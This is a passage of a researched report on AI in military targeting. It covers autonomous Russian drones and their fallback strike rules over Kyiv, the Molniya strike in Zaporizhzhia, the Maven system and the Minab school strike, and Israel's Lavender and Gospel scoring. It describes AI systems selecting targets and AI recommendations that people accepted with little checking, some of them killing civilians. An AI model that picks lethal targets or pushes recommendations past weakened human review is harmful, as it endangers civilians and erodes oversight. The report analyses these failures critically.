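Older Shaheds used satellite navigation to reach and dive on coordinates that a person had entered before launch. By autumn 2026, some Russian drones over Kyiv also carried cameras and radios. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes drones linked in a mesh network, in which each radio relays the others' signals. This lets a distant operator watch the city through a drone's camera and steer the drone, much as an FPV pilot does at the front.

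Ukraine has covered Kyiv with what Beskrestnov calls two electronic warfare domes. One jams satellite navigation, and the other jams the radio link to the operator. Neither can bring a drone down or send it somewhere harmless. A drone that flies into both loses its two outside sources of guidance but still has its fuel and explosive. Beskrestnov concludes, as UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* translates it, that Russia is shelling Kyiv "practically 'at random'" using the drones' autonomous guidance.

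His account fits a change in where the drones hit. On 1–3 October, jet drones struck two of Kyiv's bridges over the Dnipro. *INSIDE THE RADIO RELAYS GUIDING RUSSIAN DRONES OVER KYIV* (The Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) points out that they hit specific parts of the structures. Beskrestnov believed at the time that Russia had hidden one to three radio relays inside the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia May Be Running Secret Mesh Relays Inside Kyiv*. If Ukraine has since learned to jam those links, one would expect scattered hits. But the Russian planners may simply have picked different targets.

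### Two fallback rules

Beskrestnov told The New Voice of Ukraine that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different algorithm on 2 December. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, writes that as a result, a drone that jamming has knocked off its target now strikes wherever it is.

Under the search rule, the drone dives at the first object its detector scores above the confidence threshold. If it finds none, it flies until it runs out of fuel and falls, then explodes on whatever it hits unless its designers built the fuse to disarm itself.

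Even a detector that does very well in tests becomes dangerous if the drone keeps searching until it finds something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for a target, and that there is no real target on the drone's path. If *f* is this error rate and *n* is the number of objects the drone has passed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is 39% after 5,000 objects and 86% after 20,000. The formula treats the errors as independent. They are not quite independent, because a detector that mistakes one kind of roof for a fuel store will do so again on the next street. But a big city has so many cars, roofs and tanks that a low error rate per object is still no protection.

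A timer or a lost-signal flag could trigger the rule to strike on the spot, without a detector. Where the drone is at that moment determines what it hits, which over Kyiv is usually homes, streets or shops.

In both cases a person made the deadly choice beforehand, by writing the rule or loading it into the drone. Jamming only creates the condition that triggers the rule, though The New Voice of Ukraine's headline says it "forces" the drones to attack chaotically. The designers could have programmed the drone to make its fuse safe once it lost both signals, which it could do without knowing its location, or to dive before it reached the built-up area. If Beskrestnov has the rules right, they did neither.

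The people who launched the drones also cannot have thought jamming unlikely. In October, Murdoch reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) that Russia was fitting Gerans with visual navigation. Engineers who go to that trouble expect jamming. A fallback rule for something designers expect on most flights over a city is closer to the main plan than to an emergency measure.

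Beskrestnov says that jamming protects the bridge or headquarters a Russian planner targeted, but the drone then explodes somewhere unplanned. Shooting it down outside the city would avoid this trade-off, but he says that Ukraine makes its own jammers and has to import the missiles that work against these drones. His post is partly an appeal for those missiles, so he has a reason to stress the limits of jamming. However, Rushton (2026), in *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*, had described the same shortage of effective interceptors two months earlier.

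### What the evidence supports

Nobody disputes that the drones hit these places. Reporters photographed the burnt cars, the shopping centre and the bodies, and one picture shows a Geran-5's jet engine lying in front of the German embassy. The engine is enough to identify the weapon, but not to explain why it came down there. Klitschko said that falling debris had set fire to cars in a car park in the same district, so air defence may have hit that drone first. If so, where it fell is not evidence about its software. The same problem affects much of the map of 2 December, because Klitschko attributed the damage in at least four districts to debris.

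Beskrestnov's claim about the guidance rests on the pattern of hits. He wrote on the day of the attack, too early for anyone to have examined a computer from one of the drones and published the findings, and he told readers that they could see the effect "from the events of the day". Rescue workers also called the strikes chaotic and knew of no hits on military sites, according to h.ua. This is reasonable evidence that many drones missed the targets a planner would have chosen, but other causes could produce the same scatter. A drone without satellite signals drifts if it navigates by its motion sensors alone, and visual navigation can fail over cloud, smoke or snow. The wind and the force of a missile strike can also scatter the wreckage of drones that are shot down.

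The reports on visual navigation make random strikes harder to explain. If the Geran-5 can navigate by matching camera images to stored pictures, jamming satellite signals should not stop it from reaching the coordinates a person entered. If the strikes were random, either the picture matching failed, these drones lacked it, or the people who launched them did not much care where they landed.

The most detailed technical analysis is *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian open-source research group. It reports that a module called Susanin is used in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone. The module has about as much computing power as a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized hobbyist computer. That is enough to match camera images against a map, and computers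 of that class can also keep a drone on a target that an operator has marked. The institute links finding and classifying new targets to a more powerful computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The module it identifies in the Geran-5 therefore explains how the drone navigates, but is weak evidence that the drone chooses what to hit. A photograph of a Jetson board from the December wreckage would be much stronger evidence, and a copy of the board's files would be better still.

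The Midgard OSINT Review, which rates its confidence in each claim, is also cautious about the Geran-4. It states with high confidence that one version has a camera seeker in its nose. It also cites reports that an operator can mark a target and leave the drone to finish the attack, which would make it similar to the smaller Ukrainian quadcopters with target lock. It describes the question of whether Russia used that version in the October strikes on Kyiv as an "intelligence gap".

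Some of the hits on 3 December do not look random. Three strikes in Obolon landed on or close to shopping centres. ABC News notes that one of the malls was an Epicenter, part of a chain of large household-goods stores that Russia has attacked across Ukraine. A missile had hit the same store before. The explanation that needs the fewest assumptions is that people chose these targets in the ordinary way and entered the coordinates. A detector trained to find warehouses may also have picked out the malls' big flat roofs. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since officials tend to describe a place by the nearest landmark, which in a modern suburb is often a mall.

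Zelensky called the attacks of 2 December "absolutely conscious". This is compatible with Beskrestnov's account, because sending 35 jet drones towards a capital during working hours is a deliberate act even if no one knows which street each will hit.

Russian sources add little. The Russian government has long maintained that it strikes only military and related targets, which is hard to reconcile with either the opera house or a rule to strike on the spot. In September, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that Molniya drones search for and strike targets by themselves, but its source was Beskrestnov, via a Telegram channel. After a drone hit the office of the head of Ukraine's security service, the Russian business news site BFM.ru also reported his view that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of neural networks on drones. The experts it cites expect autonomous guidance to spread.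 Both stories repeat Beskrestnov's assessment, so they do not independently confirm the claim in the Ukrainian press.

Another suggestion is that Russia is using Kyiv to tune its guidance software. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing autonomous drones on the southern city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, which would be a precedent. To tune the software, engineers need to know how each flight ended, but a drone behind a radio dome sends back no video. They could compare the planned targets with the photographs and addresses that appear within minutes of each strike. This would show where the drones landed, but not the detector's scores or the reasons for them. The suggestion is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it explains the Kyiv attacks.

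### From Libya to Zaporizhzhia

Weapons have compared the ground with stored pictures for about 40 years. The Molfar Intelligence Institute traces the method to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. It contrasts the Susanin module with the Russian Kh-101 cruise missile's equivalent unit, which weighs about 20 kilograms and runs on a 25-megahertz processor. Cheap, light computers can now run this kind of software, and much more demanding programs, on drones that Russia can afford to launch in hundreds.

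The claim that a drone had attacked people without a link to an operator first drew wide attention in 2021. That March, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting from a year earlier, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, among the weapons used to hunt down their convoys. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and said its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator.

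Newspapers soon went well beyond the report by saying that a robot had killed a person on its own initiative for the first time. The panel named no victim of a Kargu-2 and presented no flight record or computer to show which mode the drones were in. Its sentence on the convoys also grouped the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted aircraft. The maker, STM, had advertised machine learning and an autonomous mode, but after the report its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The report is fair evidence that someone took a drone with an autonomous mode to war, but it does not establish that anyone used that mode or that a drone killed anyone while in it.

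In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian winged drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a camera, stored terrain images and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board. Around the same time, Ukrainian officers reported finding a thermal camera and an Nvidia computer in a Shahed-type drone marked MS001. Both drones could have run object-detection software, but the same parts could also be used for visual navigation or for following a vehicle that an operator had marked. The parts alone therefore don't show which of these tasks the software performed.

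The strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case so far. It killed three civilians near a petrol station: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone that killed them was one of about six Molniyas flying together, none of which was transmitting. Investigators who examined the wreckage of Molniyas found video cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

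From this they reconstructed how the drone makes its decisions. A person programs it to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software looks for something like a propane tank and steers the drone into it. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that on 6 July the drone crashed into a wall instead, and that its fragments killed the three people.

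This evidence is far better than the evidence from Kyiv or Libya, because a missing antenna rules out an operator and code can reveal a target list. But Ukrainian officials did the examination, and the wreckage they showed reporters came from other drones, not the one in the fatal strike. Nvidia told the newspaper that the photographs showed its modules, which it does not sell in Russia but which are easy to buy elsewhere and have many uses. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the modules the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, a more careful claim than most headlines made. Despite its title, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion piece, says only that this "may be the first case" of a Russian drone choosing and striking a target entirely by onboard AI.

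| Case | What people chose | What the software reportedly chose | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Where and when to launch | Possibly which vehicles or people to attack | One passage in a UN report |
| V2U, 2025 | The area to search | The target within it | Recovered computers |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station | The tank or other object to hit | No antenna, readable code |
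| Geran-5, Kyiv, December 2026 | The city and the fallback rule | The place to strike after losing both signals | The pattern of hits |

### Whether these drones are autonomous weapons

A Geran that follows the search rule meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages a target by itself. When the drone fails to reach the target its crew entered, its software picks another that nobody in the crew has seen.

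A Geran that strikes wherever it is fits the definition less well. It engages something, but it seems odd to say that it selects a target, since it would have dived just the same over a park, a hospital or an empty field. The German V-1 flying bomb of 1944 measured its distance with a small propeller and dived after a set count. It killed thousands of people in and around London, but hardly anyone would call it an autonomous weapon. The definition may therefore cover a drone that discriminates between targets but not one that strikes wherever it is, even though the second is worse for the people below. The law of war already forbids the second kind of strike, because nobody directs it at a specific military objective.

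The Zaporizhzhia case is contested for a different reason. If the operator chose the petrol station as the target, the software chose only the point of impact, and the Molniya would be semi-autonomous. Guided missiles have long been able to aim for the weak part of a ship that an operator has chosen. But the code reportedly contains a general class of object, so the drone would presumably dive at any tank that resembled its training pictures, even one at the wrong petrol station. The classification depends largely on how far from the programmed location the software may search, a setting that has not been made public.

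Some analysts hold that no battlefield is yet fully autonomous, as the Euromaidan Press article *Killer robots don't exist yet…* argues, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Meduza notes that until this year, both armies used machine vision at scale only to follow targets an operator had already chosen. People still plan the raid, pick the city, load the maps and launch the drones. The Molfar Intelligence Institute treats navigation without satellites and automatic target locking as things Russia already does, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for reports of weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

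The opposing view allows for people on the battlefield, because a weapon can be autonomous even when people direct everything around it, just as a mine is automatic although a soldier buries it. For the people at the petrol station, it matters most whether anyone could have looked at the scene and called off the attack, and the missing antennas indicate that nobody could. The Molfar Intelligence Institute also argues that hardware and software are already good enough for the last step to full autonomy, and that an army with masses of cheap drones can tolerate even a 25% error rate. That is true if the army counts only its hits, but when several hundred drones attack a city, an error rate that high exposes residents to a large number of strikes on wrong targets.

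Armies are not leaving battles to machines, but a drone in Zaporizhzhia probably chose its own target in combat and killed people in the process. There is a serious possibility that the same happened in Kyiv, though this depends on one adviser's reading of the map. Nobody has shown that it happened in Libya.

The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Those experts could be right about a drone that dives only on a confident match with a military vehicle and otherwise makes its fuse safe. In Kyiv on 2 December, such a drone would probably have killed fewer people than one that struck wherever it was. It could use the same kind of camera and computer, but the army that launched it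 would have to accept that many of its drones would come down without exploding.

Ukraine may soon have to write such rules itself. Its forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July. By late August, Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

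## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for planning strikes. It is a decision support system, and US commanders say that people approve every strike it helps to plan. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible. US records still listed the building as a military site, and people involved in the inquiry later said that Maven had recommended it as a target.

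### From a yellow box to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main contractor, and its Maven Smart System is now the project's best-known product. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

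Maven first gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources. Staff used to collect such data from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says that collecting it took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

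Detectors then search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a user checks the label. A confirmed object can go on a target list. The same list can include sites that intelligence staff recorded years earlier, so a building can be on it even if no detector found it.

When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes a ranked list of aircraft, ships or missile units that could attack it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that people previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

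Language models let staff query all this material in ordinary English. At the start of the war, Maven used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They also summarise documents and suggest courses of action. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can ask for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

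Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the model to select targets. There is no public evidence that Claude, rather than another part of Maven, suggested the school as a target.

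### What the speed figures measure

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and both cells dealt with targets that they had to hit before the chance passed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well 20 people would check a long list of fixed sites.

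As a rough calculation, 20 people each working 12 hours on 1,000 targets would have about 14 minutes per target, while 2,000 people would have 24 person-hours. That exaggerates the difference, because the larger cell would spend most of its time collecting data. If Cukor's 3% is taken literally, it would have about 43 minutes of analysis per target. The software saves a lot of labour, but a cell that shrinks to match the saving can still end up with less time to think about each target.

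CSIS gives a count for the first day of the war, and Klare reports the White House's count for the first 38 days. CENTCOM's count for 11 March appears in a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | About 3 minutes |
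| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 4 minutes |

These intervals are averages for the whole force and do not measure how long anyone spent on a decision. Staff had found the first day's targets in advance. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand. They struck almost 9,000 targets between them in 12 days, so this may come to about an hour per target. The American rate fell by more than half after the first day, which suggests that this preparation contributed substantially to the peak.

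CSIS describes the number of strikes on the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, credited computer vision with making targeting ten times as fast and language models with a further fivefold gain. If those gains multiply, targeting became 50 times as fast while strikes rose tenfold. By then, something other than software was probably limiting the number of strikes, perhaps the supply of missiles and aircraft or the time that approval takes.

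The military benefit is real. Two people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that its speed reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

### Accuracy, and why it matters little here

The published accuracy figures for Maven come from 2024 Pentagon data, which Air Force Times cited after the Minab strike. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

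Those numbers are out of date. CSIS says that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since the exercises, but no newer official comparison seems to be public. A single percentage also counts missed targets and false alarms together, though only false alarms put civilians on a target list.

There is little evidence on whether Maven protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the software's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the US introduced it, with no sign that it had reduced harm. This gives reason to doubt claims that AI makes bombing more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began.

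None of this explains the strike in Minab, where the mistake was about what people used the building for. The school was a fixed building that US intelligence had known about for years, and a perfect detector would have confirmed only that there was a building at those coordinates.

### A record that stayed wrong

Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. The Washington Post found from satellite images that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. After the strike, Reuters found the school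 in Iranian business listings.

In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, this tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The central database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

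The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. Its age alone cannot explain the mistake, because a picture from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground. To notice the mistake, a reviewer would have had to compare the picture with an older one or wonder why a naval building had a playground, and at least one analyst did so.

It is unclear which agency should have corrected the entry. Every site in the target database has an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency in this case was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed the information to CENTCOM. Sources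 also disagree about what the label said. One told the Post that the building was listed as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Bloomberg's sources later described the entry as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Planners added hundreds of sites to the target set in the weeks before the war. Nobody has established whether the school was among them, though a former senior defence official said they would have been surprised if it was not already on a list. Bloomberg's sources said Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

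### The checks before launch

People had several chances to catch the error. Legal advisers review each nominated target, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. But three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

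Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could ask for computer vision software to find changes between satellite pictures. This is a weakness, because the software is good at detecting changes but runs only after a person has noticed something. Nobody has said whether any reviewer asked for a comparison.

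Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for such work after adopting a plan in 2022, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department later eliminated the positions.

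People labelled the building, software reportedly put it on a list of recommended targets, and people accepted the recommendation. The name and rank of the person who approved the target are not public.

### The strike and the dead

The governor of the province put the strike at around 10.45 a.m., about an hour after the campaign began. A father gave a later time, telling the Washington Post that the school had phoned him to collect his two sons and that he arrived at around 11.20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. On either account, the school was still full when the missiles hit, although attacks elsewhere in the country had been under way for an hour or more.

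The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two cruise missiles. The father remembered three or four explosions, some of which may have been hits on the neighbouring base. President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

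Iranian authorities released several counts, some of which Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) sets out by date.

| Who gave the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Washington Post reported in March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | No total in its breakdown | At least 110 |
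| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | 119 in a collage of photographs |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |

The judiciary's figure of 110 children is probably a mistake, because its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. It also listed 26 teachers and four parents. An internet blackout made the figures hard to check at first. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group later documented victims by name and age, including more than 100 schoolchildren. The totals vary by 18, but most counts of children are close to 120.

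### The unpublished inquiry and the UN's finding

An American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March, the preliminary inquiry had blamed outdated targeting data. The Pentagon then gave the case to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version of the report in April, but CENTCOM held on to it. In July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, reported that leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review, which would help explain how a school came to be on the target list.

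Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose and that "mistakes are made". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

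The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the strike and that this was a war crime. The experts found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. They also concluded that the building was the intended target, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and so ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base. If they are right, the weapon worked as intended and the only error was the choice of target.

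The mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm that the building was a military objective "more than mere negligence", according to its report as quoted in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission held that the US had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

Recklessness is hard to establish from outside. US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, so the mission did not learn from them what the commanders knew. The 2019 note shows that one analyst knew about the changes, but not that anyone who approved the strike did. The records as a whole provide a better argument for recklessness. Some American target data in Syria in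 the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and auditors had warned about the database. A command that knows its records become outdated, and attacks a thousand sites without ensuring that each is rechecked, accepts that some of the records will be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded more narrowly in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

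The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the US had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which commissioned the mission. Neither response addressed the database. In March, CENTCOM had declined to comment on the strike, or on any role AI might have had in it, while the inquiry was open. Cooper did say of the campaign in general that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. When asked about the flaws in its databases, the Defense Intelligence Agency said its analysts' work was thorough.

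### People, stale data or software

The first reports largely cleared the software. Officials told the New York Times in March that human error had probably caused the mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have done so. Albergotti, who made the fullest case for this view, wrote that the base would have been a "deliberate target", which staff choose in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures, whereas the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti's sources thought AI was unlikely to make such a mistake because a closer look at the satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

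That is a good argument that software could have prevented the strike, provided someone had set it to search the internet for every target. We can conclude less from it about the software CENTCOM was actually using, which, if Bloomberg's sources are right, passed the school along as a recommended target.

Bloomberg's September investigation drew on accounts from people involved in the internal review. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the failures they described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that some CENTCOM personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

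Both versions rely mainly on anonymous officials, who may have had reasons for what they emphasised. In March, the Pentagon was committing itself to Maven. On the 9th, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. By September, people close to the review may have preferred to spread the blame beyond the analysts who kept the records. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't check how much weight the investigators gave to each failure.

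The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile because they address different questions. The officials in March were explaining how the record had become wrong years before Maven recommended anything, while Bloomberg's sources were explaining why nobody caught the error in 2026. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person could still have relied on a recommendation.

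Crootof would blame the Pentagon's entire targeting process. In Afghanistan, American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021, and she attributes both strikes to operators who read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they expected. Misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, according to research she cites. The military would still make this kind of mistake without Maven. But Crootof also warns that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and more widely, so by her argument the software could also be at fault.

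Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### What faster software changes when the record is already wrong

Maven may have made the false entry more dangerous, most clearly by increasing the number of strikes, although it did not create the entry. If one record in 500 (an invented rate) failed to reflect a change like the one in Minab, a force striking 100 sites a day would hit such a place about once every five days. At 1,000 sites a day, it would hit about two a day, and over 13,000 targets, about 26.

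A slower force that eventually worked through the same list would hit the same 26 places unless it learned something along the way, but it would have a better chance to do so. At the first day's rate, US forces struck about 40 targets in each hour after they hit the school, while a force a tenth as fast would have struck four. Planners who could strike only 100 targets on the first day might also have left out a single building beside a provincial naval base.

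The effect of checking time is harder to judge. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That can be true if commanders spend the hours they save on verification. In Iran, they appear to have used much of that time to strike more targets. But extra time does not guarantee that errors are corrected. Staff had years to correct the entry for the school and reviewed the building more than once, but left the entry unchanged. A rule requiring a new image and a named reviewer before any old record could enter a strike plan would probably have helped more than a few extra hours.

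Finally, Maven changes how reliable a record looks. A ranking of targets by importance depends on their labels, so a school wrongly labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility ranks as one. Maven also shows old entries on the same map as live video. CSIS describes how users compare weapons by time, distance and fuel, but mentions no comparable score for how old a target's record is or when somebody last confirmed it. If the screen shows neither, a busy officer could easily assume that somebody has checked a tidy list of coordinates. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" for this reason.

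Software could also help fix the problem. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for people to examine. In Minab, such a check could have found the playground and the business listing. It would also raise false alarms that people would have to review. If it flagged 5% of 13,000 targets and each flag took an hour to resolve, the work would take 650 hours, or about one week for 16 analysts.

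## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used a program called Gospel to propose buildings as targets and one called Lavender that reportedly scores people by how closely their data resemble those of known militants. Both are decision support systems, and the military says its analysts check every target. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published their testimony in a joint investigation, *‘Lavender’* (April 2024).

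### What each program looks for

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, locates and evaluates targets such as buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations, according to Wood and colleagues. A source cited by Common Dreams said the army once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now produce 100 in a day. That rate would be a 730-fold increase if sustained all year, but the real increase was probably smaller because the source compared a slow year with what may have been an unusually productive day.

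Lavender's developers trained it to find people by giving it data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, from which it learned the features they had in common. It then searched for these features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) recounts that an intelligence officer described a similar scale to the Associated Press. The reported inputs included family connections, relatives' past detentions and intercepted phone calls.

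A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gives examples of such features without naming Lavender. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Changing phones and moving house are weak signs of militancy in a war that drives most people from their homes.

Lavender's score is an inference from behaviour, because an analyst can't confirm membership of an armed group by looking at a new picture, as they can with a claim about a building. The score also depends on whom the developers counted as militants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of militants included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on them would treat some civilians' communication patterns as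 signs of militancy. The officers said Lavender did sometimes mark police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

Officers also had to set Lavender's confidence threshold. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they were short of targets. This would normally have raised the share of wrong names on the same days that commanders were pressing for more targets.

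### From a name to a house

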